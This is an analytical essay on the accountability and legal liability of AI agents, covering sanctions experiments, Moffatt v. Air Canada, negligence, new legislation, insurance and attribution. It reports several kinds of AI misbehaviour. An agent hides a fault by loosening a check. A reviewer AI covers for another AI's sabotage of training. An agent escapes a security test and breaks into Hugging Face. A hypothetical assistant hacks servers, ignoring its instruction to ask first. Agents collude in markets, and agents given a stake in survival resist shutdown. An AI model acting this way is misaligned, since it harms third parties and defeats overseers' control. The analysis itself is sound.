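People regularly hold companies to account, even though companies have no bodies or feelings. Bovens notes that courts often treat an organisation as a single actor, so they don't have to work out which official did what. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group is fit to bear responsibility if it meets three conditions, none of which is having feelings: it faces a significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

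A lack of feelings therefore doesn't disqualify an AI agent. But a company has its own money to lose, and the people who run it can foresee a fine and want to keep their jobs. If the household agent were fined and paid with the family's card, the family would lose the money. DeBardeleben adds that a language model often starts each call afresh unless developers build in some continuity, so it isn't clear what would remain to suffer the penalty.

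Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, agrees that nobody can currently shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an agent, and proposes to give agents something to lose. They would hold their own digital wallets and build up public scores for past work, which they could pledge as collateral. An agent that broke a deal would damage its score. But under the same proposal, an agent can issue itself an identity as soon as somebody starts it up, so an operator could escape a bad score by starting a new agent, unless everyone else refused to deal with newcomers.

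A developer might instead train an agent to value its own continued operation, so that the threat of shutdown would matter to it. DeBardeleben accepts that this could produce something like deterrence but thinks the risks outweigh the benefit. Such an agent would have a reason to conceal its defects and resist shutdown, and the threat would work only if people could reliably carry it out without giving the agent new reasons to evade them. Employers have the same problem with frightened employees, but they wouldn't choose to create it.

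However well an agent predicts the consequences of its actions, it still needs a stake in them. For example, an agent may correctly predict that loosening the accuracy setting will hide a fault. If its only goal is to finish the run, that prediction gives it no reason to stop and may help it find a neater shortcut.

The distinction between engineering feedback and a sanction is harder to defend, because both follow a bad act and can make it less likely to happen again. DeBardeleben says that a sanction changes the future of the person who acted, whereas an update changes a product, but a sceptic could reply that these are two descriptions of the same process. Bovens's definition gives a better reason for the distinction. In an accountability relation, consequences follow a judgement on the actor's explanation, and a developer can retrain a model without asking it for one. The prospect of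 a sanction can also deter someone in a situation they have never faced. A travel agent who has never been offered a kickback can work out that she might lose her job for taking one. Retraining may carry over to situations the developers never tried, but they can't assume it will.

A reader can reject this distinction and still accept the conclusion. Even if retraining counted as punishment, someone other than the agent would still have to notice the wrong booking, decide that it was wrong, and retrain the agent.

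### Experiments with penalties

Researchers have tested how agents behave when other agents, or a supervising program, can penalise them. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted a public goods game that economists had run with people. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a language model each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. In a group of *N* agents, one that contributes *c* tokens ends this stage with

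(20 − *c*) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / *N*

If all seven agents are in the same group, an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens keeps those 20 but loses about 4.6 from its share of the pot, so it ends up 15.4 ahead. Yet each agent gets 12 more tokens when all contribute fully than when none do.

Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups. In one of them, members could afterwards spend a token to take three from another member, or spend a token to give another member one. It would take six of these punishments, costing the free-rider 18 tokens, to wipe out the gain from free-riding. The other group had no rewards or punishments. Results for some of the models, next to those for people in the original experiment, were as follows:

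| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The Llama agents contributed as much as people did while hardly ever punishing each other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence because the models generally preferred rewards. That inference is weak, since a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. The o3-mini agents are better evidence for the doubt, because they always joined the group with sanctions and still contributed only about half of what they had.

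The o1-mini results are harder to interpret. These agents mostly chose the group without sanctions, and one agent's explanation was that, with no way to enforce cooperation, it did best by contributing nothing. Sanctions might have changed their behaviour, or models inclined to free-ride may also prefer to avoid sanctions. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because the agents picked their own groups, so random assignment would have been more informative. The models are also old, and most had only five runs each.

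In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) imposed the penalties from outside. They used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two agents ran rival firms that sold the same two products. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that agents in this position divided the market, each specialising in one product, although nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't talk to each other.

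The new experiment compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- Some agents just had the goal of maximising profit.
- Others also had a written ban on collusion in their instructions.
- For the rest, a program watched the public market data for signs of collusion and could move a firm from a warning to a fine and then to suspension. Firms that behaved better could return to good standing.

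Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 to 4, according to how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded what independent competitors would produce. The average score was 3.1 without rules and 1.8 with penalties. Severe collusion fell from 45 runs (50%) to five (5.6%). The written ban made no reliable difference.

Their explanation is deterrence. Let Δπ be the extra profit that a firm gets from colluding in a round, *p* the probability that evidence of collusion triggers a penalty, and *S* the expected cost of the penalty once triggered. Collusion stops paying when

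*pS* ≥ Δπ

If colluding for one round is worth $100 to a firm and the chance of being caught is one in four, the penalty must be at least $400 to deter it. A firm that only wants profit would then comply even if it had no objection to collusion.

The results fit this account but don't establish it. Agents that faced penalties also received a notice every round with their current status, a reminder of the penalties and advice on how to recover, while the written ban was a fixed text. So the agents may have responded to the prospect of losing money, or to instructions that were more frequent and more specific. A cleaner experiment would keep the notices the same and vary the fine or the chance of detection. If deterrence explains the results, collusion should fall as *pS* approaches Δπ, and a stern notice about a one-dollar fine should reduce it very little.

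Even a clear result would show only a limited kind of deterrence, because these agents were assigned the goal of profit and fines reduced it. The same fine might have no effect on an agent with a different goal. The result would still be encouraging in one respect, because it would suggest that penalties could influence an agent that has no interest in its own survival. But the penalties came from a program that people had built to detect collusion and impose fines, which is the kind of surrounding arrangement that DeBardeleben says an agent needs.

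### What an agent can contribute

An agent that can't bear consequences may still be able to explain what it did. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part in accountability by preparing for questions. While working, an agent would keep a "trace", a record of the situation at each decision, the options it considered, what it chose and what happened. Afterwards it would pick out the relevant parts and answer questions about them, including "what if" questions.

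They illustrate this with an invented earthquake rescue. A delivery robot meets an unmapped obstacle and arrives hours late. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow one only when the map is at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The operator shortens the limit to an hour and sends a large drone with the urgent supplies. Nobody punishes the robot, and doing so would be pointless. The household agent might similarly report that it had taken the term dates from last year's email, and the company could then make it check the year.

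The robot's answer is useful because the rule it cites produced its behaviour. A language model's explanation isn't guaranteed to identify what produced its behaviour, because the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. A plausible explanation may leave out the deciding factor. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but this can't be judged from how fluent their explanations are. Cranefield and Oren leave open the research problem of how to determine whether an account soundly explains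 what an agent did.

People are unreliable about their own reasons too. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that scientists' thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves, which is one reason research communities expect them to document their work so that others can check it. The assistant company can likewise treat the agent's explanation as a lead to follow up, by looking at which emails the agent opened and which dates it entered. A better check is to run the task again without last year's email and see whether the mistake goes away.

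### Structural trust

The central rule in the arrangements behind DeBardeleben's structural trust is that whatever proposes an action should not also be its only approver and auditor. In the simulation example, one component drafts a change and another examines it and the evidence for it. Sensitive changes wait for further approval. The component that carries out changes has limited access, and an auditor later reviews many decisions for signs that the checks are weakening or the agent's authority is growing. DeBardeleben concedes that most of these controls are ordinary reliability engineering.

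For the Lisbon trip, a separate program could compare the dates with the school's website before anyone charges the card. A second copy of the same model, reading the same out-of-date email, would be a much poorer check. A reviewer can also share a bias with the system it reviews. DeBardeleben describes a simulation by Anthropic in which one AI system sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI system reviewing its work declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

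DeBardeleben partly accepts the objection that all this is unnecessary because a company that has to pay for bad bookings will find its own ways to prevent them. Nobody looks for accountability inside an autopilot or a medical device, after all. But the threat of liability prevents a loss only if it leads to a check before the agent acts, and that depends a good deal on who can claim compensation. The company has much less reason to prevent the hotel's $360 loss if the hotel can't find out whose agent made the booking.

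### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

All of this assumes that some person or company can rightly answer for what the agent did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias challenged this in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for a machine because they can know and control what it will do. When a machine keeps learning while in use, its makers and users may be unable to predict its behaviour even in principle. Blaming them then seems unfair, and there seems to be no point in blaming the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

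Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices about who will answer for a technology, not on how complicated it is. People can accept responsibility for things they can't predict in detail. A dog owner answers for a bite she didn't foresee, because she chose to keep a dog and let it off the lead.

DeBardeleben makes a similar point about an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of a security test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and no human had directed each of them. But people at OpenAI had decided to tell the agent to pursue advanced attacks, to reduce its tendency to refuse such work, and to rely on containment that failed. They can explain those decisions, and saying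 that the model "went rogue" directs attention away from them.

Johnson's reply works well for accountability, because a company can agree to explain failures and pay for them whether or not it foresaw them. It works less well for moral blame. If a company tests its agent very carefully and the agent still does something nobody could have anticipated, the company may owe compensation without having done anything wrong. Koskinen adds that scientists usually accept an instrument they don't understand only if somebody trustworthy does understand it and takes responsibility for it. Someone can take responsibility for an opaque AI system, but there may be nobody who fully understands it.

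There can also be too many people to blame. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and his simplest solution is to hold the whole organisation to account and let it sort out individual blame internally. This helps when a dozen employees of one company worked on an assistant, but less when the model, the platform and the assistant come from three companies that each blame the others.

When an automated system fails, blame may fall on whoever was nearest, a problem Madeleine Clare Elish named in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, a human operator with little real control can absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the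 speed sensors, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand in confusing conditions, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public blame went to them, although years of automation had left pilots with little practice at manual flying.

An "approve" button can shift the blame for an agent's mistake to the user. For example, an agent presents a finished itinerary late in the evening, with the dates in small type, and a parent taps the button. When the dates turn out to be wrong and the family misses its flight, the company says that the customer confirmed the booking.

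People who approve an agent's actions sometimes deserve blame. If the app had warned in large letters that the flights fell in term time and the householder tapped "approve" anyway, the company could fairly blame the householder. Approval would be worth little if nobody ever had to answer for giving it. Blame should depend on whether the person had the information, time and power to prevent the mistake. Bovens likewise thinks it morally better to judge individuals by what they contributed than by the position they held.

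The same test applies to the company's own staff. An employee who has to approve 400 bookings an hour has nine seconds for each one. If a booking for the wrong week gets through, whoever set the quota is the person to question.

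## Liability of the people and companies behind an agent

When an AI agent makes a wrong booking, questioning the people behind the agent may explain the error, but a family that wants its fare back needs to find someone who is liable. Nobody can sue the agent itself, so a court has to connect what it did to a person or company. Courts usually do this through contract, negligence or product liability, and a victim with no claim under one may have a claim under another.

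### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case on the subject was a dispute between Jake Moffatt and Air Canada over about 650 Canadian dollars. Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the airline's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could still claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights in both directions and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still wouldn't pay.

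Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and carelessly made, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why. Rivers thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* is one of several accounts that attribute the phrase to the airline, but it was Rivers's description of an argument that the airline had barely made. He held that the chatbot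 was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on that website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares he lists add up to $10 more than the total he used, so Moffatt seems to have been slightly short-changed.)

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it a milestone, but an incremental one because earlier law had dealt with pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The case was also easy in some ways. Moffatt was a customer, so the duty of care was obvious. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, and a company that does produce its terms might do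 better. The chatbot only gave advice, whereas an agent might have bought the tickets.

### When an agent's purchase binds its principal

If an agent buys the tickets, its principal may have to pay for them. With human agents, this depends on whether the agent had actual authority from the principal, or apparent authority because of how the principal behaved towards the seller. A principal who knows the important facts about an unauthorised purchase can also ratify it afterwards, either expressly or by keeping the benefit.

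If the family's agent, which has a limit of $1,500, finds a fare of $1,400, it has actual authority to pay. If it instead pays $2,400, the airline has to argue that the agent had apparent authority. The airline has a decent argument if the family has paid for six earlier trips over the limit without complaint. Its argument is much weaker on a first booking, because an agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have permission. If the family notices the next morning and calls the airline at once, it hasn't ratified the purchase. If the family says nothing and flies to Lisbon, it has probably ratified the purchase and owes the full price.

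These rules may not apply to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) by the US law firm Dickinson Wright. On this view, the family bought the $2,400 tickets itself, much as if it had clicked on the wrong fare. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, also allows software to form a binding contract that no human has reviewed.

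The instrument view fits online shopping better, since an airline that doesn't know it is dealing with an agent can't form a belief about the agent's authority. But under this view, the seller could hold the family to a purchase above their $1,500 limit. A limit the card company enforces is much safer than one the family only types into the agent's instructions.

A court may still undo a deal that was obviously a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades in which a glitch had led one trading program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority upheld the trades because the seller's programmer had not known, when writing the program, that the buyers would be making a mistake. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen the price as an error. Suppose the family's agent persuades the buyer's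 agent to pay $5,000 for the old bicycle. The programmers presumably never thought about that bicycle, so the sale might stand under the majority's approach. The dissenting approach gives a more sensible answer here, but traders would find it harder to know in advance which deals are final.

### Negligence and defective products

Authority determines who is bound by a deal, but many of the harms agents cause don't arise from deals. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and thereby caused a kind of loss the defendant could have foreseen.

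The family could bring such a claim over the wrong week in Lisbon if, for example, the assistant company had never tested whether its agent reads school calendars correctly. A court could reduce the award if the family was also careless. If the family lost $400 and was 25% at fault for ignoring a clear warning, it would recover $300.

The hotel with a calendar full of provisional bookings is in a worse position because it has lost only income. Courts in England and in most US states are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, particularly between strangers. The hotel's best claim may be in contract against the family, because each booking is an agreement. But if the hotel allowed free cancellation, cancelling did not break that agreement. The hotel can protect itself in future by asking for deposits, but guests who book by hand would have to pay them too.

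Under strict product liability, a victim has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. US courts long hesitated to call software a product, but Dickinson Wright reports that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead. Product liability helps people who suffer physical harm, for instance if an agent orders the wrong dose of a medicine. It offers little help to a family that has lost a fare, since US product liability law mostly leaves purely financial losses to contract.

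### An assistant that breaks into a server

Negligence claims are harder when an agent does something drastic that nobody asked for. IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) works through a hypothetical example. The paper came from a working group of more than 20 people, mostly lawyers, including employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google.

Alice uses an AI agent from Company Y as her personal assistant. She keeps her details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z, and she tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact action. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that time, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get her details. This disrupts Z's business and makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. According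 to the agent's written reasoning, it recognised that it should ask Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

Z and its customers have plainly suffered losses. The working group considered what each party might have done to prevent them, and each potential defendant has some answer to a claim:

| Party | What it could have done | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosed its known weaknesses | It had no dealings with Z and couldn't foresee every use of its model |
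| Supplier of the browser tool | Blocked websites known to be harmful | The tool worked correctly |
| Company Y | Tested the agent for unsafe behaviour and added approval steps | It warned users that the agent might act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Set limits and watched the agent | She told it to ask first |
| Cloud provider Z, if its customers sue | Secured its servers | It met the industry standard |

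The first difficulty is whether Y owes a duty of care. In Singapore, the harm must be foreseeable and the parties must also be close enough to each other in the eyes of the law. Y has no relationship with Z or with Z's customers. If Y owed them a duty anyway, it might owe one to everyone its agent could reach through the internet. Some members replied that Y controls how the agent works and sells it for use at scale, so it should have potential victims in mind. That seems right for an agent that Y has designed to act across other people's websites, although a court would still have to limit the duty.

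Foreseeability depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. The type of harm must be foreseeable, but not the way it comes about. A company that runs a trading agent can foresee that someone may lose money, so it doesn't escape liability just because the agent lost the money in a strange way. If the court describes the harm as "financial loss", Y probably could have foreseen it. If the court describes it as "identity theft after a break-in", Y can argue that nobody expects this from an assistant that books classes. Some members argued that everyone now knows agents are unpredictable, so even unexpected harms are foreseeable. Others objected that this leaves no limit on what a defendant should have foreseen.

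Events have since weakened Y's argument. The working group met between March and May 2026, and in July OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face. Dickinson Wright quotes OpenAI's explanation that its models were "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", which fairly describes what Alice's agent does. A company that sells a similarly capable agent today would have trouble convincing a court that such a break-in was unimaginable.

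Causation may be the hardest element to prove. The break-in could have resulted from the model's training, Y's design, Alice's instructions, or some combination of them. Z would need access to logs, code and perhaps training data that belong to other companies. The agent's written reasoning suggests that a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference, since the agent disregarded the one she gave. But such reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the behaviour, so a court can't treat it like a confession. Even if Z proved what had happened, the court would have to divide the loss between several companies.

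Most of the group thought existing law could deal with many cases involving agents, but they accepted that everyone in this case might have taken reasonable care. If so, a negligence claim fails and the loss stays with Z and its customers, who had no say in whether Alice used an agent.

The group considered strict liability as the alternative, perhaps with one company paying the victims first and then recovering shares from the others. Critics in the group worried that this would treat a company that tests its agents carefully just like one that doesn't. That objection is overstated, because a careful company should have fewer accidents and so pay less, even if it gets no credit for care after an accident has happened. The stronger objection is that the losses could be almost unlimited. The group discussed caps and a limit on how many steps removed from the agent a victim could be and still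 claim.

### New rules in California, Europe and Washington

Legislators have started to close some of these gaps. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the text of California's AB 316, which has been part of the state's code since January 2026. If a plaintiff alleges that an AI system caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue in defence that it did so autonomously. "Used" is broad enough to cover Alice and the family as well as the companies.

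AB 316 doesn't make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, which legislators clarified shortly before passing the bill, according to the California Legislature's official analysis, *AB 316* (2025). So Y could not argue in California that "the agent did it", but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which may have much the same effect. The law's main effect is to prevent the kind of argument that Air Canada tried and to make defendants talk about their own conduct.

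The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Victims don't have to prove fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, but they can defend themselves by showing that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect.

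The new rules in Directive (EU) 2024/2853 cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 onwards. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", which would have left out that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". Member states must also put the rules into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

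Nobody in the Singapore example could claim under the Directive, however. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but only where the victim is a natural person, and it excludes property or data used solely for professional purposes. Under its recitals, financial loss and breaches of privacy aren't enough on their own. Z can't claim because it is a company, and its customers can't because they lost money and privacy. The family could claim if the agent wiped its holiday photographs, but not if it booked the wrong week. The Directive thus solves much of the problem of proof, but for kinds of harm that today's agents seldom cause.

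In the United States, the most specific proposal concerns hacking. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The existing Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intent, which is hard to show when a company didn't know what its agent was doing. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would change this in two ways:

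- Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking.

Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offences. The rule for developers suits the Singapore example well, because it depends on what the developer knew about its agent and doesn't require a relationship with Z. The rule for operators is harder to understand, at least in this summary, because recklessness is normally a state of mind and it isn't clear how a court would find it in software. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley describes users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", which makes more sense. Alice doesn't seem reckless under that standard.

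The bill's prospects are uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that a Senate hearing the day before the announcement ended without agreement on what to do next. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to overspending or phantom bookings. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act may be more useful to the hotel. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

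Plaintiffs are suing AI companies without waiting for Congress to act. Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. A non-profit filed one, relying on California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general filed the other and has also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The outcomes will clarify existing law more than hypothetical cases can.

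### Contracts that pass the cost to customers

Legislators are trying to place liability on developers, but some developers are using contracts to shift it to others. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. In the Singapore example, Company Y's terms likewise hold Alice responsible for everything the agent does. If every company in the chain uses such terms, the cost falls on whoever had the least power to negotiate.

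There is a reasonable case for letting companies divide the risk by contract. The deployer knows what the agent is for and can choose which accounts it enters, while the model's developer may know neither. A business that uses agents for purchasing can also negotiate protections, such as a right to cancel any order within a week. But contract terms tend to reflect each party's bargaining power rather than its control over the agent. For example, a small travel company can't retrain the model it rents, and a family booking through the company can't inspect it.

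Contracts generally bind only those who sign them. Z never agreed to Y's terms, so those terms can't stop Z from suing Y or the model's developer, although Singapore courts may consider a disclaimer when they decide whether a duty of care exists. A developer that pays Z can still recover the money from its customer if the customer has promised to indemnify it. Statutes such as Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act give consumers some protection by restricting disclaimers in certain cases. IMDA's working group left open how far a company should be able to escape responsibility just by warning that agents are unpredictable.

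### When liability prevents harm

Who pays for harm affects how much of it occurs. Suppose a company that runs agents can buy a safeguard for $100,000 a year, which would reduce the annual chance of an agent causing outsiders a $10 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $150,000 a year (1.5% of $10 million), so it is worth buying when everyone's costs are counted together.

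The company, however, counts only what it expects to pay. Let *q* be the probability that victims trace the harm to the company and make it pay, *L* the loss, and *A* the company's assets. If the company is strictly liable, a safeguard that costs *C* and reduces the chance of harm from *p*₀ to *p*₁ saves it money when

*q* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*L*, *A*) > *C*

The term min(*L*, *A*) is the smaller of the loss and the assets, since a company can't pay more than it has. Three companies facing the same risk would then reach different decisions:

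| Company | Expected saving from the safeguard | Buys it for $100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent, always traced | $150,000 | Yes |
| Solvent, traced half the time | $75,000 | No |
| Assets of $1 million, always traced | $15,000 | No |

With these numbers, a solvent company buys the safeguard only if victims trace the harm to it more than two-thirds of the time. If victims always trace the harm, the company buys the safeguard only if it has more than about $6.7 million in assets. A contract that moves liability from a large developer to a small customer can therefore result in nobody buying the safeguard, even though the customer is legally liable.

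Courts could make up for imperfect tracing by raising damages. If victims trace half of all incidents, doubling the damages restores the saving to $150,000. But a court would need to know how many incidents went untraced, and doubling the damages makes no difference to a company that can't pay the original amount. Criminal penalties can work better against such a company because its managers can still go to prison. Murphy has made this argument for the AI Agent Accountability Act.

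Under negligence, if courts treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care, a company that buys it owes nothing after an accident, while one that doesn't buy it expects to pay 2% of $10 million, or $200,000. This gives companies a stronger incentive to buy the safeguard than strict liability does, but only if victims can prove carelessness. If victims succeed less than half the time, even a solvent company that they can always trace is better off without the safeguard. Given the difficulties in the Singapore example, a success rate that low is plausible.

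A cap on damages has the same effect as a lack of assets. If legislators capped liability at $1 million to encourage innovation, even the richest company would save only $15,000 by buying the safeguard.

The problem of assets also affects proposals to give agents their own legal status. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (2023), Daniel Gervais and John Nay argued that wrapping an AI system in a legal form, such as a limited liability company, would give victims a definite target for legal action. They also wanted developers to build knowledge of the law into agents and to train other agents to check compliance. A definite target would help with tracing, but if an agent's company held only $5,000, its owners could risk causing $10 million in harm while standing to lose very little, unless the law required the company to hold more capital or buy insurance.

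These figures leave out reputation, lost customers and conscience, any of which might persuade a company to buy the safeguard anyway. These pressures matter less for a small company that few people have heard of and can close down and reopen under another name.

### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to have insurance, partly because many drivers couldn't pay for a serious crash. Legislators could likewise require anyone who deploys agents with wide access to carry, say, $10 million in cover. IMDA's working group left insurance for future study.

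If the company with assets of $1 million has to buy full cover, its insurer expects to pay $200,000 a year without the safeguard and $50,000 with it. An insurer that can check that the safeguard is in place can therefore reduce the premium by $150,000. Spending $100,000 on the safeguard then saves the company $150,000, which restores the incentive that its lack of assets had removed. The insurance also pays victims in full. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the company now spends $150,000 a year on the safeguard and the premium, whereas before it faced expected payments of only $20,000. Some companies would go out of business as a result, but that isn't necessarily bad, since they were profitable only because other people were carrying their risk.

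This depends on the insurer being able to observe the safeguard. If it can't, it charges $200,000 either way, and the company has no reason to spend another $100,000. Victims still get compensation, but just as many accidents happen. Insurers often deal with this by making customers pay the first part of any loss, but a company with $1 million can't pay more than that, so the safeguard would still save it at most the original $15,000.

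Insurance for agents is also hard to price. Motor insurers have decades of data on millions of broadly similar drivers, but agents differ greatly in what they can do, and an update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so last year's claims may not predict next year's well. Premiums set too high make useful agents too expensive, and an insurer that sets them too low may go out of business.

Many agents could also fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% chance a year of a $10 million loss. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, or $200 million, and premiums will roughly cover them. Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model, and that each year there is a 2% chance that a flaw in it makes every agent fail. The average is still $200 million a year, but most years have no claims and a bad year has claims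 of $10 billion. This concern is realistic because nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined run on models from three developers. Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by making operators contribute to a shared fund, though they have also capped what victims can recover.

Insurance also can't make up for poor tracing. If victims can identify the company behind an agent only half the time, the insurer expects to pay half as much in claims. The most it can then offer for the safeguard is a $75,000 discount, which is still too small to persuade the company to buy the safeguard.

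## Tracing an agent's actions to someone answerable

A hotel that wants compensation for phantom bookings first has to find out whose agent made them. If it would rather refuse to deal with that agent again, the hotel has to recognise the agent when it returns. Blame, exclusion and deterrence through liability all depend on attribution, which means linking an act to whoever is behind it.

Suppose the household agent has spent $2,400 on flights against a limit of $1,500. To sort this out, people need to know which agent acted, for whom, and with what authority. The assistant company needs to identify the agent to find its log and stop it. The airline needs to know whom to bill. The family and the company need proof of the limit to settle whether the agent exceeded it.

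### What a shared password destroys

The easiest way to let an agent buy tickets is to give it the family's airline password and card number. In *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that this habit has spread quickly. When an agent buys tickets this way, the airline's record shows that the family's account bought four tickets at 2:07 pm. The record would look the same if the householder or a thief had bought them.

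A family with an honest complaint can't prove that the agent made the purchase, and a dishonest one can blame the agent for something the family bought and regrets. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that people can't credibly deny what they did. Employers have the same problem. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a log may show that an employee's account opened a system but not whether the employee or an agent was using it.

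A password also lets the agent do anything the family can do on the site, such as spend the family's air miles. The $1,500 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, which the airline can't see.

Companies can recreate this problem when they try to protect passwords. Some send their agents' requests to outside services through a proxy, a program that adds the password to each request so that the agents never see it. Vinay Thakker, a technology executive interviewed in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), warns that if all the agents behind the proxy share one credential, they look identical in the logs. An airline that receives bookings from 100,000 households through one such login could not ban one household without banning them all.

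### The same payment with a signed delegation

Thakker says an agent should always have its own identity, and when it does a task for one person, each request should carry that person's identity too. The agent can then do only what both the agent and the person are allowed to do, and the logs show both identities.

Tobin South and colleagues proposed a way to do this across the internet in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. OpenID Connect provides an ID token, a signed digital statement of who a user is. They add a similar token for the agent, and a delegation token in which the user authorises that agent to do particular things. Making a digital signature requires a secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

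The Lisbon purchase could then go as follows:

1. The assistant company gives the household's agent its own identifier and secret key.
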